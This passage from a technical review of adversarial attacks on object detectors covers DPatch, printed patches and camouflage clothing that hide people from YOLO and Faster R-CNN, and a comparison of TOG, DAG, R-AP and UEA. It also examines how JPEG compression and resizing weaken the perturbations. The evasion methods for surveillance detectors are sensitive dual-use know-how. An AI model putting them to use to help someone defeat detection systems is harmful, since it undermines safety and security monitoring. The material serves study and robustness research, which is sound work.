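|---|---|---|
| None | 75.10 | 65.70 |
| Untargeted | 2.90 | 3.4 |
| Targeted | 0.98 | 1.85 |
| Trained on the other detector | 1.72 | 0.02 |
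| Trained on COCO images | 28.00 | 24.34 |

The paper reports an overall score of 0.00 for the untargeted patch on YOLO, but the scores it lists for the 20 classes average 3.4. The patch's label also greatly affects the result. On Faster R-CNN, a patch labelled "cow" reduced the score to 0.38%, while one labelled "boat" reduced it only to 33.50%.

All these tests were digital, and Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, found a serious flaw in them. Liu and colleagues never kept the patch's colour values within the range that an image can hold, so no printer or screen could reproduce the patch. Lee and Kolter repeated the attack on YOLOv3 and compared it with a simpler one, which raises the ordinary training loss on the real objects:

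| Test on YOLOv3, COCO images | DPatch, mAP (%) | Lee and Kolter's patch, mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| Colours unrestricted, patch fixed in one corner | 9.2 | 0.25 |
| Valid colours, patch at random positions, sizes and angles | 39.6 | 13.8 |

The last row changes two things at once, so the colour limit may not account for all of the lost strength. It does show that DPatch is weak under conditions closer to a physical attack, and that much of the weakness comes from its loss. Lee and Kolter suggest that this is because the single grid cell containing the patch dominates the loss, and the detector can satisfy the loss there by recognising the patch while still finding everything else. In their own loss, every cell that overlaps a real object contributes.

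They also printed their patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam. It suppressed detections of objects that it didn't touch, even moving ones, but had less effect on distant objects and failed against very confident detections. They show example frames but give no success rate.

### Hiding people

People are harder targets than stop signs because they vary more in appearance and their clothes bend. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) trained a single patch that people can print and carry to hide from YOLO. One term in the training loss lowers the objectness score at the person's position, which is enough to hide them. The loss also includes printability and smoothness terms, which serve the same purposes as in the attack by Eykholt and colleagues. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) reports that the printed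 patch hides people from YOLO.

*Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* covers clothing and accessories with patterns instead, and attacks Faster R-CNN. The optimisation keeps each pattern close to a natural image, such as a picture of a dog, so that it looks like an ordinary print. For its first 100 rounds, the attack uses only the RPN loss, averaged over the proposals:

L_rpn = mean of [ D(sᵢ, background) + sᵢ · ‖dᵢ − d′‖₁ ]

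The term D measures how far the score sᵢ of proposal i is from the background score. The other term measures the distance between the box dᵢ and a deliberately wrong position and shape d′. Because sᵢ multiplies this distance, a box with a score of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with 0.1, and boxes that the RPN will discard have little influence on the attack. Once few good proposals remain, the attack adds losses on the second stage's labels and boxes.

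The optimisation also stretches and bends the patterns at random, as cloth would. The paper tests this and the RPN loss separately, on simulated people in 20 virtual scenes, with eight patterned areas on each person. The table gives the share of views in which a VGG-16 Faster R-CNN still recognised a person:

| Attack | Standing (%) | Walking (%) | Sitting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 95 | 98 |
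| Full camouflage attack | 7 | 4 | 46 |
| Classification loss only | 18 | 6 | 54 |
| All losses, without bending the patterns | 66 | 33 | 76 |
| ShapeShifter | 70 | 39 | 78 |
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 77 | 31 | 78 |
| Extended sticker attack | 85 | 48 | 87 |

Modelling the cloth matters far more than attacking the RPN. The classification-only version does slightly worse, but it drops the loss on the final boxes as well as the RPN loss, so the missing RPN loss may not explain the whole difference. The older attacks, ShapeShifter and the sticker attack, are at a disadvantage here because they were designed for flat, rigid signs.

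Volunteers then wore the patterns while walking towards the camera and changing posture. The detector recognised them as people in 865 of 3,693 video frames, or 23%. Motion blur, poor light, distance and steep angles all weakened the attack. Ordinary natural images printed on the same areas had almost no effect in still photographs, so not just any busy pattern would work.

Attacks again tended to transfer better between detectors with the same backbone. Patterns computed on the VGG-16 detector cut the recognition rate of SSD, which also used VGG-16, from 75% to 13%. They cut YOLOv3's rate from 100% to 69% and RetinaNet's from 100% to 72%.

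### Pedestrian patches in 2026

Newer detectors are still vulnerable to printed patches. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, trained a patch called TriPatch against each of eight detectors. The training lowers the confidence of "person" boxes, reduces their overlap with the real person, and penalises overlap among the highest-scoring boxes.

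Daedalus showed that boxes are more likely to survive NMS when they overlap less, yet Yan and colleagues say that the overlap penalty helps NMS delete the remaining boxes. The penalty contains the boxes' scores, so it may instead help by lowering them. Removing any one of the three losses weakened the attack on YOLOv5.

The next table gives mAP, with each detector's own output on clean images counted as 100%. The first three columns of results use INRIA, a collection of pedestrian photographs. Every TriPatch figure is for a patch trained on the detector it attacks.

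| Detector | Thys and colleagues | Physical camouflage | TriPatch, INRIA | TriPatch, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 5.66 | 48.62 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| YOLOv3 | 13.89 | 54.40 | 11.98 | 1.33 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8.74 | 63.82 | 2.15 | 0.40 |
| YOLOv4 | 19.67 | 64.21 | 18.87 | 11.25 |
| YOLOv5 | 13.39 | 53.67 | 6.19 | 3.55 |
| YOLOv8 | 16.24 | 58.91 | 7.42 | 2.78 |
| YOLOv9 | 15.78 | 57.63 | 6.95 | 2.52 |
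| Faster R-CNN | 39.41 | 61.87 | 28.40 | 8.31 |

YOLOv2 and the small YOLOv3-tiny lose nearly all their accuracy. Faster R-CNN resists TriPatch best on INRIA, and YOLOv4 resists it best on COCO. YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 both keep less accuracy than YOLOv4, so newer detectors aren't necessarily safer. The 2019 patch still works well, and against YOLOv4 it is almost as strong as TriPatch. The camouflage attack does poorly, perhaps because it is designed to spread patterns over much of the body.

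Yan and colleagues write that INRIA is generally the easier dataset to attack, but the opposite holds in their results for all eight detectors. They also present the attack as black-box, although the low figures in the table come from patches trained on the detector under attack. When they applied patches to other detectors, the mAP on INRIA stayed below 45% for every pairing, so a good part of the effect transfers.

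The physical evidence is more limited. Volunteers wore a printed patch 24 centimetres square at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and at angles of up to 30 degrees, with 20 trials for each combination. Yan and colleagues report high success rates and call 1.5 metres a far-range condition for surveillance. Most surveillance cameras are much further from people, so a patch this size would cover only a few pixels of the image.

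## Four attacks measured on the same detector

Most of the results so far come from the papers that introduced the attacks, and each team chose its own detectors, images and limits. Chow and colleagues compared their own attack, TOG, with DAG, R-AP and UEA on a single Faster R-CNN. The detector has a VGG16 backbone, takes images of 600 by 600 pixels, and scores 67.37% mAP on the clean PASCAL VOC 2007 test set.

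### Effect, time and distortion

These are the results for the untargeted version of each attack:

| Attack | mAP (%) | Total time per image (s) | Largest change (scale of 0 to 1) | Pixels changed (%) | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.37 | 0.14 | – | – | – |
| DAG | 3.56 | 7.99 | 0.024 | 49 | 0.999 |
| R-AP | 4.78 | 4.04 | 0.082 | 53 | 0.994 |
| UEA | 18.07 | 0.17 | 0.343 | 96 | 0.652 |
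| TOG | 2.64 | 1.68 | 0.031 | 98 | 0.862 |

The total time includes the 0.14 seconds the detector takes to process any image. Structural similarity (SSIM) is 1 for two identical images and falls as they differ more.

Chow and colleagues call TOG the most powerful of the four, but its lead over DAG is only 0.92 points. Another table in the same paper gives DAG's score on this detector at this image size as 2.84%, not 3.56%. That 0.72-point discrepancy is nearly as large as TOG's lead, so the ranking of the two attacks is uncertain.

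The differences in speed are much larger. At these rates, the 4,952 test images would take about 11 hours with DAG, 5.6 hours with R-AP, 2.3 hours with TOG and 14 minutes with UEA, not counting the time needed to train UEA's generator. Chow and colleagues explain that DAG and R-AP are slower than TOG because they need more than 30 steps, while TOG needs 10.

DAG is the slowest attack and changes the image least, while UEA is the fastest and changes it most. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the largest change is about 6 levels for DAG and 87 for UEA.

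The largest change is nearly the same for DAG and TOG, at 6 and 8 levels, but TOG's typical change is far larger. Chow and colleagues also report the L2 norm divided by the number of pixels, which is 0.000058 for TOG. Multiplying by 360,000 pixels gives an L2 norm of about 21. If the change were spread evenly over the image's 1.08 million colour values, each would change by 0.020, or 5 levels. The same calculation gives roughly 0.2 levels for DAG and 0.9 for R-AP.

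UEA's perturbation is about 17 levels if the norm was measured at 600 by 600 pixels, or 8 levels if it was measured at 300 by 300 pixels, the size that UEA's generator produces.

TOG reaches a slightly lower mAP than DAG, but its typical change is about 30 times as large. Chow and colleagues attribute the low distortion of DAG and R-AP to the extra steps these attacks take, but the kind of step probably matters more. A single signed step of TOG moves nearly every colour value by 2 levels, which is already ten times DAG's typical change at the end of its run. Finding out which attack is stronger would require stopping them all at the same distortion.

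### What structural similarity measures

SSIM compares the averages, the variances and the covariance of two images. Programs usually compute it in small windows and average the results. If a perturbation leaves the average brightness of a window unchanged and is unrelated to the picture, the formula reduces to approximately

SSIM ≈ 2v / (2v + n)

where v is the variance of the clean window and n is the variance of the perturbation. Take a perturbation with a standard deviation of 5 levels. On a patch of grass whose brightness has a standard deviation of 30 levels, SSIM is 1,800/1,825, or 0.99. On a smooth wall with a standard deviation of 5 levels, it is 50/75, or 0.67. The measure thus penalises noise most where a person would notice it most easily.

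UEA's SSIM of 0.652 conflicts with the judgement of Wei and colleagues, who looked at a few examples and called its perturbations imperceptible. Winter and colleagues found visible artefacts at a similar SSIM, 0.63, when they tested the stronger setting of another attack, CAA. TOG's 0.862 is close to the 0.86 they measured for a mild setting of EBAD, Cai and colleagues' ensemble attack, where the changes were hard to see.

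### Why UEA did worse than in its own paper

UEA reduced this Faster R-CNN to 18.07% mAP, whereas Wei and colleagues had used it to reduce theirs to 5%. Chow and colleagues attribute the weaker result to image size. UEA's generator always produces images of 300 by 300 pixels, and enlarging them to 600 by 600 interpolates between the pixels, which weakens the perturbation. The other three attacks compute their perturbations at the detector's input size.

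The paper's own data support this explanation, since UEA cuts the same detector's score to 3.86% when the detector runs on 300 by 300 images. The 18.07% therefore reflects a mismatch between generator and detector more than a weakness of the method. An attacker who knew the detector's input size could presumably train a larger generator.

### Transfer to SSD and YOLOv3

Chow and colleagues then applied the perturbations to four single-shot detectors. The table gives mAP in per cent. Its last two rows are for TOG perturbations computed on SSD instead of Faster R-CNN.

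| Attack and source | SSD300, VGG16 | SSD512, VGG16 | YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | YOLOv3, MobileNet | Faster R-CNN, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.11 | 79.83 | 83.43 | 71.84 | 67.37 |
| DAG, Faster R-CNN | 75.15 | 78.38 | 81.21 | 70.37 | 3.56 |
| R-AP, Faster R-CNN | 75.77 | 76.84 | 81.80 | 69.45 | 4.78 |
| TOG, Faster R-CNN | 75.80 | 78.09 | 79.47 | 68.60 | 2.64 |
| UEA, Faster R-CNN | 47.08 | 47.66 | 51.92 | 31.88 | 18.07 |
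| TOG, SSD300 | 0.86 | 38.79 | 56.87 | 42.85 | 50.36 |
| TOG, SSD512 | 58.00 | 0.74 | 56.21 | 46.00 | 35.98 |

Adversarial images made with DAG, R-AP or TOG to attack Faster R-CNN lower the other detectors' scores by at most 4 points. Those made with UEA lower them by 29 to 40 points, although UEA is the weakest of the four attacks on Faster R-CNN itself.

*Review of adversarial examples for object detection* (2022), by a separate group, also tested the four attacks and found that UEA transferred best to SSD300 and a Darknet version of YOLO. This supports the lead UEA showed in tests by the makers of a rival attack.

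Its transfer is still weaker here than in its own paper. SSD300 lost 71% of its accuracy in Wei and colleagues' tests and 38% here. The generator's fixed size doesn't obviously explain this difference, because SSD300 takes images of exactly 300 by 300 pixels. The two teams used different SSD models, and perhaps differently trained generators.

### Shared features or sheer distortion

Wei and colleagues attribute UEA's lead to its feature loss, which targets the VGG16 backbone that both Faster R-CNN and SSD use. Chow and colleagues attribute the lead to UEA's high distortion.

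The TOG results show that a shared backbone isn't enough for an attack to transfer. Perturbations generated on the VGG16 Faster R-CNN lower SSD300's score by 0.31 points, to 75.80%, although SSD300 also uses VGG16.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the perturbation had to shrink from 600 by 600 pixels to 300 by 300, which removes much of its effect even on Faster R-CNN. SSD512 is a fairer test because TOG keeps most of its effect on Faster R-CNN at 500 by 500 pixels, but SSD512 still loses only 1.74 points. TOG attacks the detector's outputs, though, so an attack aimed directly at the shared features might still transfer.

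UEA's results on YOLOv3 are more telling because neither version of that detector uses VGG16. If UEA worked mainly by exploiting that backbone, both versions should have lost little accuracy. Instead, the MobileNet version loses 56% of its accuracy and the Darknet version loses 38%, the same share as SSD300, so UEA's effect isn't specific to VGG16.

Distortion alone doesn't explain the results well either. TOG's typical change is about 30 times as large as DAG's, but TOG perturbations made on Faster R-CNN transfer hardly any better. High distortion isn't necessary for transfer, since TOG perturbations made on SSD300, with the same limit of 8 levels, do more damage to SSD512 than UEA does. They also lower the Darknet YOLOv3's score by 27 points, compared with 32 for UEA.

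The choice of source detector matters a great deal. TOG perturbations made on SSD512 remove 31 points when transferred to Faster R-CNN, but those made on Faster R-CNN remove fewer than 2 from SSD512, even though the attack, the perturbation limit and the backbone design are the same. Image size may account for part of the difference, because enlarging a perturbation damages it less than shrinking it does.

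Random Gaussian noise barely affected the detectors Li and colleagues tested, but their quality limit allowed a typical change of only about 8 levels. UEA's typical change may be twice that.

Attacks with distortion close to UEA's also vary widely in how well they transfer. In Winter and colleagues' benchmark, the stronger setting of CAA (SSIM 0.63) removed 41% of FCOS's accuracy but only 11% of that of YOLOX, a newer member of the YOLO family. The attack didn't use gradients from either detector. An attack with this much distortion can evidently do damage similar to UEA's, but it doesn't always.

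Both factors probably contribute. UEA distorts fairly early layers of the backbone, where different networks may compute similar edges and textures, which would explain the damage to YOLOv3. The OSFD results of Ding and colleagues also suggest that attacking features helps even at a fixed perturbation size. To estimate how much each factor contributes to UEA's effect, one could enlarge TOG's perturbations until their SSIM also fell to 0.652, or shuffle UEA's perturbations as Xie and colleagues did with DAG's. Chow and colleagues did neither, so the size of each contribution is unknown.

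### Why published scores are hard to compare

Winter and colleagues consider it almost impossible to compare attacks from their published scores, and give three main reasons.

Many papers state a limit ε on the perturbation, but its meaning varies. In EBAD, ε limits the largest change in the finished image, so a setting of 10 gives exactly 10 levels. In CAA, ε limits each step, and Winter and colleagues measured an average largest change of 44 levels at a setting of 10 and 56 levels at a setting of 30. OSFD's setting of 5 gave 7 levels.

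**Success rates.** Like ShiftAttack, EBAD and ASC each have their own definition of success. Suppose that, after an attack, the only box near a dog has an IoU of 0.4 with it and the label "cat". EBAD accepts boxes with an IoU above 0.3, so it would count this as a successful mislabelling if "cat" was the chosen label. ASC, which makes objects vanish, requires an IoU above 0.5 for a detection, so it would count the dog as having disappeared. Two papers could therefore report the same success rate for quite different effects.

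Most teams test their attacks on the COCO or PASCAL VOC datasets, but they use different subsets. Ding and colleagues, for example, tested OSFD on a sample of 2,000 images. The four attacks here also differ in test data, since Li and colleagues tested R-AP on 3,000 COCO images and the other three teams used PASCAL VOC.

Nguyen and colleagues independently make much the same complaint. They add that some attacks target every class and others only a few, and that black-box attacks differ in how many times they may query the victim. They say so few comparisons exist because many teams haven't released their code, and the released programs often depend on incompatible software, which makes them hard to run on the same detectors.

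The same attack can have very different effects on two implementations of the same detector. Winter and colleagues ran TOG's untargeted attack on the YOLOv3 from TOG's own code, and its mAP fell from 78.72% to 1.88%. The mAP of the MMDetection library's YOLOv3 fell only from 75.84% to 59.47%. They left TOG out of their benchmark because of this difference.

Some of Winter and colleagues' TOG results also differ from the original ones. The fabrication attack left the YOLOv3 from TOG's own code at 37.09%, whereas Chow and colleagues had reported 0.25% for YOLOv3 with Darknet-53. Winter and colleagues don't discuss the gap, which may come from the two teams preparing the images or scoring the boxes differently.

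### Metrics that separate the kinds of damage

To make attacks comparable, Winter and colleagues run them on the same seven detectors and the same PASCAL VOC 2007 test images. They supplement mAP with two scores:

- **AP_loc** is average precision with all classes merged into one. A dog labelled "cat" still counts as found, so the score reflects only whether the detector puts boxes in the right places.
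- **The classification success ratio (CSR)** is the share of real objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly. For each object, the evaluator takes the most confident box with an IoU above 0.5 and checks its label.

To see how the two work together, suppose an image contains ten objects and the detector finds and labels all of them correctly before the attack.

| Effect of the attack | AP_loc (%) | CSR (%) |
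|---|---|---|
| Four objects get a wrong label | 100 | 60 |
| Four objects vanish | 60 | 60 |
| Ten false boxes appear elsewhere and outrank the real ones | 50 | 100 |

The second row shows that CSR depends on localisation failures, although Winter and colleagues describe it as independent of them. A vanished object lowers CSR as much as a mislabelled one, because the denominator counts all real objects. CSR therefore needs to be reported alongside AP_loc. Dividing by the number of objects found would isolate labelling errors better.

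AP_loc and CSR distinguish between real attacks. On YOLOv3, EBAD removed 51% of CSR but only 20% of AP_loc, as expected of an attack that changes labels. OSFD cut AP_loc from 79.6% to 5.2% and CSR from 85.8% to 25.6%. The detector therefore still found and correctly labelled a quarter of the objects, although its mAP was only 6.6%, probably because false boxes outranked the correct ones. A similar share of objects could still have been detected correctly under DAG, R-AP and TOG, despite the low mAP scores.

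To measure how much an attack changes the image, Winter and colleagues recommend the feature-based LPIPS score. They consider changes hard to see below about 0.2 and artefacts visible above 0.3, but stress that both thresholds come from their own inspection, not a study of viewers. The scores also vary a lot between images. CAA's stronger setting averaged 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so an attack that is invisible on most photographs can be obvious on some.

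In these measurements, the L2 norm follows LPIPS more closely than the largest change does, which suggests that it is a better limit. The match isn't perfect, since Phantom Sponges has a slightly larger L2 norm than CAA's stronger setting but a lower LPIPS score (0.23 compared with 0.31).

The benchmark measures the distortion each attack causes but doesn't hold it constant. Winter and colleagues mostly ran the attacks at the settings their developers recommend, and the average LPIPS scores in the main comparison range from 0.13 to 0.40. Readers therefore can't tell which attack would do the most damage at equal visibility.

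## What JPEG compression and resizing do to the perturbations

Researchers usually pass an attacked image straight to the detector, at the size they used to compute the perturbation. Uploading or sending a photograph normally involves lossy compression and often resizing. Both steps discard fine detail, and DAG's faint perturbations consist of such detail.

### The test behind the claim that DAG is fragile

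The claim that DAG is sensitive to compression goes back to Liao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Category-wise Attack*. They were introducing two attacks on the anchor-free detector CenterNet: DCA, which makes small changes to nearly every pixel, and SCA, which changes fewer than 1% of the pixels. To imitate an attack on a real system, they saved the attacked images as JPEG files, loaded them again and only then ran the detectors. These are the PASCAL VOC results for each attack on the detector it was made for:

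| Attack | Attacked detector | Clean mAP (%) | mAP without JPEG (%) | mAP after JPEG (%) | Accuracy removed, without and with JPEG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | 70 and 71 | 5 | 60 | 93 and 15 |
| DCA | CenterNet, ResNet-18 | 67 | 7 | 10 | 90 and 85 |
| DCA | CenterNet, DLA-34 | 77 | 5 | 7 | 94 and 91 |
| SCA | CenterNet, ResNet-18 | 67 | 6 | 31 | 91 and 54 |
| SCA | CenterNet, DLA-34 | 77 | 11 | 41 | 86 and 47 |

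DAG loses most of its effect, SCA loses nearly half, and DCA loses hardly any. Faster R-CNN has two clean scores because the two sets of results report different values for it.

SCA's perturbations survived JPEG compression better on COCO. After compression, the ResNet-18 detector scored 11% mAP (2.7% without JPEG, 29% on clean images) and the DLA-34 detector scored 6% (3% without JPEG, 37% on clean images). Liao and colleagues suggest that CenterNet is less confident on COCO and therefore easier to keep fooled. They report no COCO results for DAG.

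The comparison between DAG and DCA has several weaknesses. The attacks target different detectors, and a weakened perturbation might still fool CenterNet but not Faster R-CNN. DCA's perturbation is also nearly twice as large, with a perceptibility of 0.0051 (about 1.3 brightness levels per pixel) compared with 0.0028 (about 0.7) for DAG. Finally, the experiment sections of all three versions of the paper omit the JPEG quality setting. This setting matters because two common Python image libraries use defaults of 75 and 95, and the lower setting rounds about five times as coarsely.

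### Where the figure without JPEG came from

Liao and colleagues probably didn't measure the 5% for DAG without JPEG themselves. The 2021 conference version, *Transferable Adversarial Examples for Anchor Free Object Detection*, calls it a "reported" result, and it matches the test by Wei and colleagues, in which DAG cut a Faster R-CNN from 70% to 5%. That detector was trained only on the VOC 2007 training images, whereas Liao and colleagues trained all their detectors on the 2007 and 2012 images.

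The two DAG figures in the table probably come from different teams running the attack on different detectors. The training data can hardly explain the gap, since Xie and colleagues found that DAG did slightly more damage to detectors trained on the larger set. A weaker implementation of DAG could explain some of it, but it's impossible to tell how much without a score for the same attacked images before JPEG compression.

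The longer journal version, *Attacking Important Pixels for Anchor-free Detectors* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023), removes the evidence that DAG is sensitive to compression, and its discussion of the results no longer mentions this sensitivity. It still describes saving the images as JPEGs before the transfer tests, but its table now lists the scores without JPEG for Faster R-CNN under DAG (5% instead of 60%) and for CenterNet with ResNet-18 under SCA (6% instead of 31%). Most of the scores for DCA and SCA on other detectors are unchanged, so the table apparently mixes the two conditions.

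In the 2023 paper, a DAG attack without JPEG lowered a COCO Faster R-CNN's score from 35% to 4%. The team therefore had a working version of DAG by then, so a faulty implementation is a less likely explanation for the 60%. JPEG probably caused most of the recovery from 5% to 60%, but the exact size of its effect is uncertain.

The JPEG step also makes the paper's conclusions about transfer harder to interpret. Liao and colleagues observe that compressed DAG images barely affect CenterNet or SSD300, but DAG's effect on SSD300 was already small without compression. They measure transfer as the share of accuracy lost on the new detector divided by the share lost on the original one. JPEG reduces the loss on the original detector, so an attack that compression weakens there looks more transferable. For SCA perturbations made on the DLA-34 detector and shown to Faster R-CNN, the ratio is 0.82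 in the 2020 paper and 0.44 in the 2023 paper, although Faster R-CNN scores 44% mAP in both. The only difference is that the 2023 ratio uses the original detector's score without JPEG.

### How JPEG discards a small change

A program that saves a photograph as a JPEG does the following:

1. It converts the red, green and blue values of each pixel into one brightness value and two colour-difference values. Many programs then halve the resolution of the colour differences, which averages them over squares of two by two pixels.
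2. It cuts each of the three resulting images into blocks of 8 by 8 values.
3. It applies a cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 values of a block as 64 coefficients. The first coefficient gives the average of the block. Each of the others gives the strength of one wave pattern, from a gentle slope across the block to a fine chequerboard.
4. It divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The step sizes depend on the quality setting, and they are generally larger for fine patterns, which people notice less.
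5. It packs the whole numbers into a file without further loss.

To display the image, a program multiplies each whole number by its step size, reverses the transform and rounds the pixel values. Most of the loss happens in step 4. With the usual table, the step sizes for brightness range from 5 to 61 at quality 75 and from 1 to 12 at quality 95.

For example, one fairly fine ripple has a step size of 20 at quality 75. If its coefficient in the clean photograph is 4, an attack might add 3, which brightens and darkens pixels by up to half a level. Dividing by the step size gives 4/20 = 0.2 for the clean image and 7/20 = 0.35 for the attacked one. Both round to 0, so compression removes this part of the attack.

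Rounding can also enlarge a change. With a quantization step of 20, a clean coefficient of 9 gives 9/20 = 0.45 and rounds to 0, while the attacked coefficient of 12 gives 12/20 = 0.6 and rounds to 1. The decoder multiplies that 1 by 20, so the attack's change of 3 becomes a change of 20. In most photographs the coefficients of fine patterns are close to zero, especially in smooth areas, so rounding erases changes much more often than it enlarges them. More of the perturbation survives in richly textured areas, but it is mixed with a lot of rounding noise.

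The cosine transform preserves the root mean square of the values, so a perturbation that changes brightness by a few tenths of a level has typical coefficients of a few tenths. At quality 75, a coefficient that starts at zero must reach at least 2.5 to avoid being rounded back to zero. An attack that concentrates the perturbation in one pattern per block can make that coefficient eight times as large as the typical one, or about 3 for a typical change of 0.4 levels. That is just large enough, and only for the coarser patterns.

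The same calculation suggests that quality 75 should also have damaged DCA's perturbation, which typically changes a colour value by only about 0.7 levels. At quality 95 the smallest threshold is 0.5, which lies between DAG's 0.4 and DCA's 0.7, so Liao and colleagues may have used a high quality setting. This is a guess based on typical sizes, and a concentrated perturbation could behave differently.

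The transform could also explain why JPEG compression weakens SCA more than DCA. A change to one isolated pixel spreads over all 64 coefficients of its block. Even a 12-level change shifts a typical coefficient by only about 1.5, which is below the threshold for every pattern at quality 75 and for most patterns at quality 95.

### What rounding alone would do

Like JPEG compression, saving the image in an ordinary file could damage DAG's perturbation, because it rounds each colour value to a whole level and DAG's typical change is less than half a level.

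If the clean photograph already has whole-number pixel values, rounding erases at least four fifths of the changes at a perceptibility of 0.0015, the lowest that Xie and colleagues measured on their detectors. At 0.0027, the highest they measured, rounding erases at least 37%.

The outcome is different if the attacker perturbs a photograph already resized for the detector. Its clean pixel values are then fractions such as 87.4. Adding 0.3 moves a value across a rounding boundary about 30% of the time, and the stored value then changes by a full level. Averaged over many pixels, the perturbation keeps its strength, although rounding adds noise. Rounding could therefore make DAG fail or barely affect it, depending on when the resizing happens.

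Neither Xie and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues tested rounding separately. Saving the attacked images as PNG files, which rounds the pixel values but loses nothing else, would show how much of the damage comes from JPEG's own steps.

### DAG's stopping rule

DAG stops as soon as every target has a wrong label, so the last proposals to change label may be only just misclassified. Suppose "dog" led by 2.0 before the attack and "sheep" leads by 0.1 when it stops. The perturbation has shifted the difference between their scores by 2.1, and losing 5% of that shift is enough to restore "dog". If the attack had continued until "sheep" led by 2.0, it could have lost almost half its effect and "sheep" would still lead. One correctly labelled box is enough to detect an object, so the attack can fail even if only a few leads are narrow.

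This is an inference, because no test of DAG ran the attack past its stopping point and then compressed the images. In tests on classifiers, Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, found compression more effective against two attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation than against attacks that use a fixed budget. They suggest that this may be because the perturbations are minimal. DAG's perturbations aren't minimal, but like those two attacks, it stops at the first success.

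DCA also drops its targets once they are fooled, but it has a safety margin. According to Xie, Hu and colleagues, CenterNet reports an object when a heatmap point scores at least 0.3, while the attack targets every point above 0.1. JPEG can therefore raise a score somewhat without restoring the detection. SCA has the same margin and still loses nearly half its effect, so the margin doesn't help when JPEG erases most of an attack's changes.

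The effect of JPEG compression also depends on the perturbation's size. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) tested perturbations from the fast gradient sign method on image classifiers. JPEG often restored much of the lost accuracy when the perturbations were small, but not when they were larger.

An attack on Faster R-CNN can survive moderate JPEG compression. In *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization* (2018), Bose and Aarabi trained a generator to hide faces from a detector based on Faster R-CNN. The detector found 0.5% of faces in the attacked images, and saving the images at JPEG quality 75 raised this only to 5%. At very low quality, the detector found most faces again.

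One could test how much DAG's stopping rule contributes to this fragility by running the attack for 20 more steps after its first success, scaling the perturbation back to its earlier magnitude, and compressing both versions. If the perturbation from the longer run survived better, the stopping rule would be part of the cause.

### Showing the image at another size

Faster R-CNN and YOLO accept images of various sizes, so an attacker may not know the size at which the victim will run. Chow and colleagues computed perturbations for their Faster R-CNN at 600 by 600 pixels, resized the attacked images and ran the same detector on them. UEA's images started at 300 by 300 because its generator has a fixed size. The table gives mAP in per cent:

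| Attack, original size | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.33 | 67.85 | 68.00 | 67.37 | 67.91 | 67.76 |
| DAG, 600 | 62.89 | 59.82 | 46.58 | 2.84 | 30.96 | 13.75 |
| R-AP, 600 | 58.45 | 54.32 | 56.96 | 4.78 | 53.21 | 50.12 |
| TOG, 600 | 50.15 | 29.50 | 15.07 | 2.64 | 6.84 | 3.86 |
| UEA, 300 | 3.86 | 11.88 | 18.61 | 18.07 | 16.32 | 17.34 |

Shrinking the images from 600 to 500 pixels restores more than two thirds of the detector's accuracy under DAG and more than four fifths under R-AP. At 500 pixels, TOG still removes 78% of the detector's accuracy. At 300 pixels, the detector keeps about three quarters of its accuracy even under TOG.

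TOG behaved similarly on YOLOv3 with the Darknet-53 backbone. mAP was about 83% on clean images. Perturbations made at 416 pixels reduced it to 0.56% at that size, 25.26% at 352 pixels and 12.16% at 480. With the MobileNet backbone, mAP recovered somewhat more, to 33.41% at 352 pixels and 19.16% at 480.

Chow and colleagues conclude that TOG and UEA withstand resizing better than R-AP and DAG. This holds for TOG at every size, but at 800 pixels mAP is lower under DAG than under UEA. UEA is at a disadvantage at that size because its images are enlarged from 300 pixels, while DAG's are enlarged from 600.

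The test was fairly favourable to the attacks. Chow and colleagues resized with nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies each new pixel from a single old one, because they found it preserved the perturbations best. Going from 600 to 500 pixels removes one row in six and one column in six, and leaves the remaining 69% of the pixels unchanged. Many programs instead resize by blending neighbouring pixels, which would weaken a fine pattern further.

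Enlarging always did less damage to the perturbations than shrinking. Chow and colleagues attribute this to the fine detail that shrinking removes, but lost detail can't be the whole explanation. Enlarging by nearest neighbour keeps every original pixel and repeats some, yet at 700 pixels it raises the detector's mAP on R-AP's images from 4.78% to 53.21%. The repeated rows and columns stretch the pattern and shift it relative to the positions where the backbone computes its features, and the objects become larger relative to the anchors. This misalignment alone is apparently enough to weaken some attacks.

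R-AP also complicates the explanations based on size and stopping. Its perturbations are typically several times as large as DAG's, and in its original experiments it ran to the last permitted step on every image. Yet its perturbations survive less well than DAG's at 500, 700 and 800 pixels, and better only at 300 and 400. Perhaps R-AP depends more on exact alignment because it attacks the scores and offsets of particular anchors, but Chow and colleagues didn't test this.

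An attacker could prepare for resizing by averaging the gradient over several image sizes at each step. Random resizing has helped perturbations transfer between segmentation networks, and attacks on printed signs use the same kind of averaging.

### JPEG as a defence against an attacker who ignores it

JPEG is an attractive defence because it needs no training and works in front of any network. In the tests by Räber, Plesner and colleagues, it raised the time to classify an image from 5 to 8 milliseconds. They used ten easy classes from ImageNet, a JPEG quality of 25 and an iterative attack limited to 8 brightness levels. These are the accuracies for a convolutional network and a vision transformer:

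| Classifier | No defence (%) | JPEG, attacker ignores it (%) | JPEG, attacker allows for it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 4 | 98 | 21 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1 | 56 | 4 |

These results concern classifiers only. With the same defence, ResNet50 has 98% accuracy against an unprepared attacker but 21% against a prepared one, so testing only against the former can be misleading. ResNet50 was vulnerable to the ordinary attack at JPEG qualities of 75 and 95 but not at lower settings. Against the prepared attacker, no setting preserved much more than a fifth of its accuracy at this strength.

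### How an attacker allows for compression

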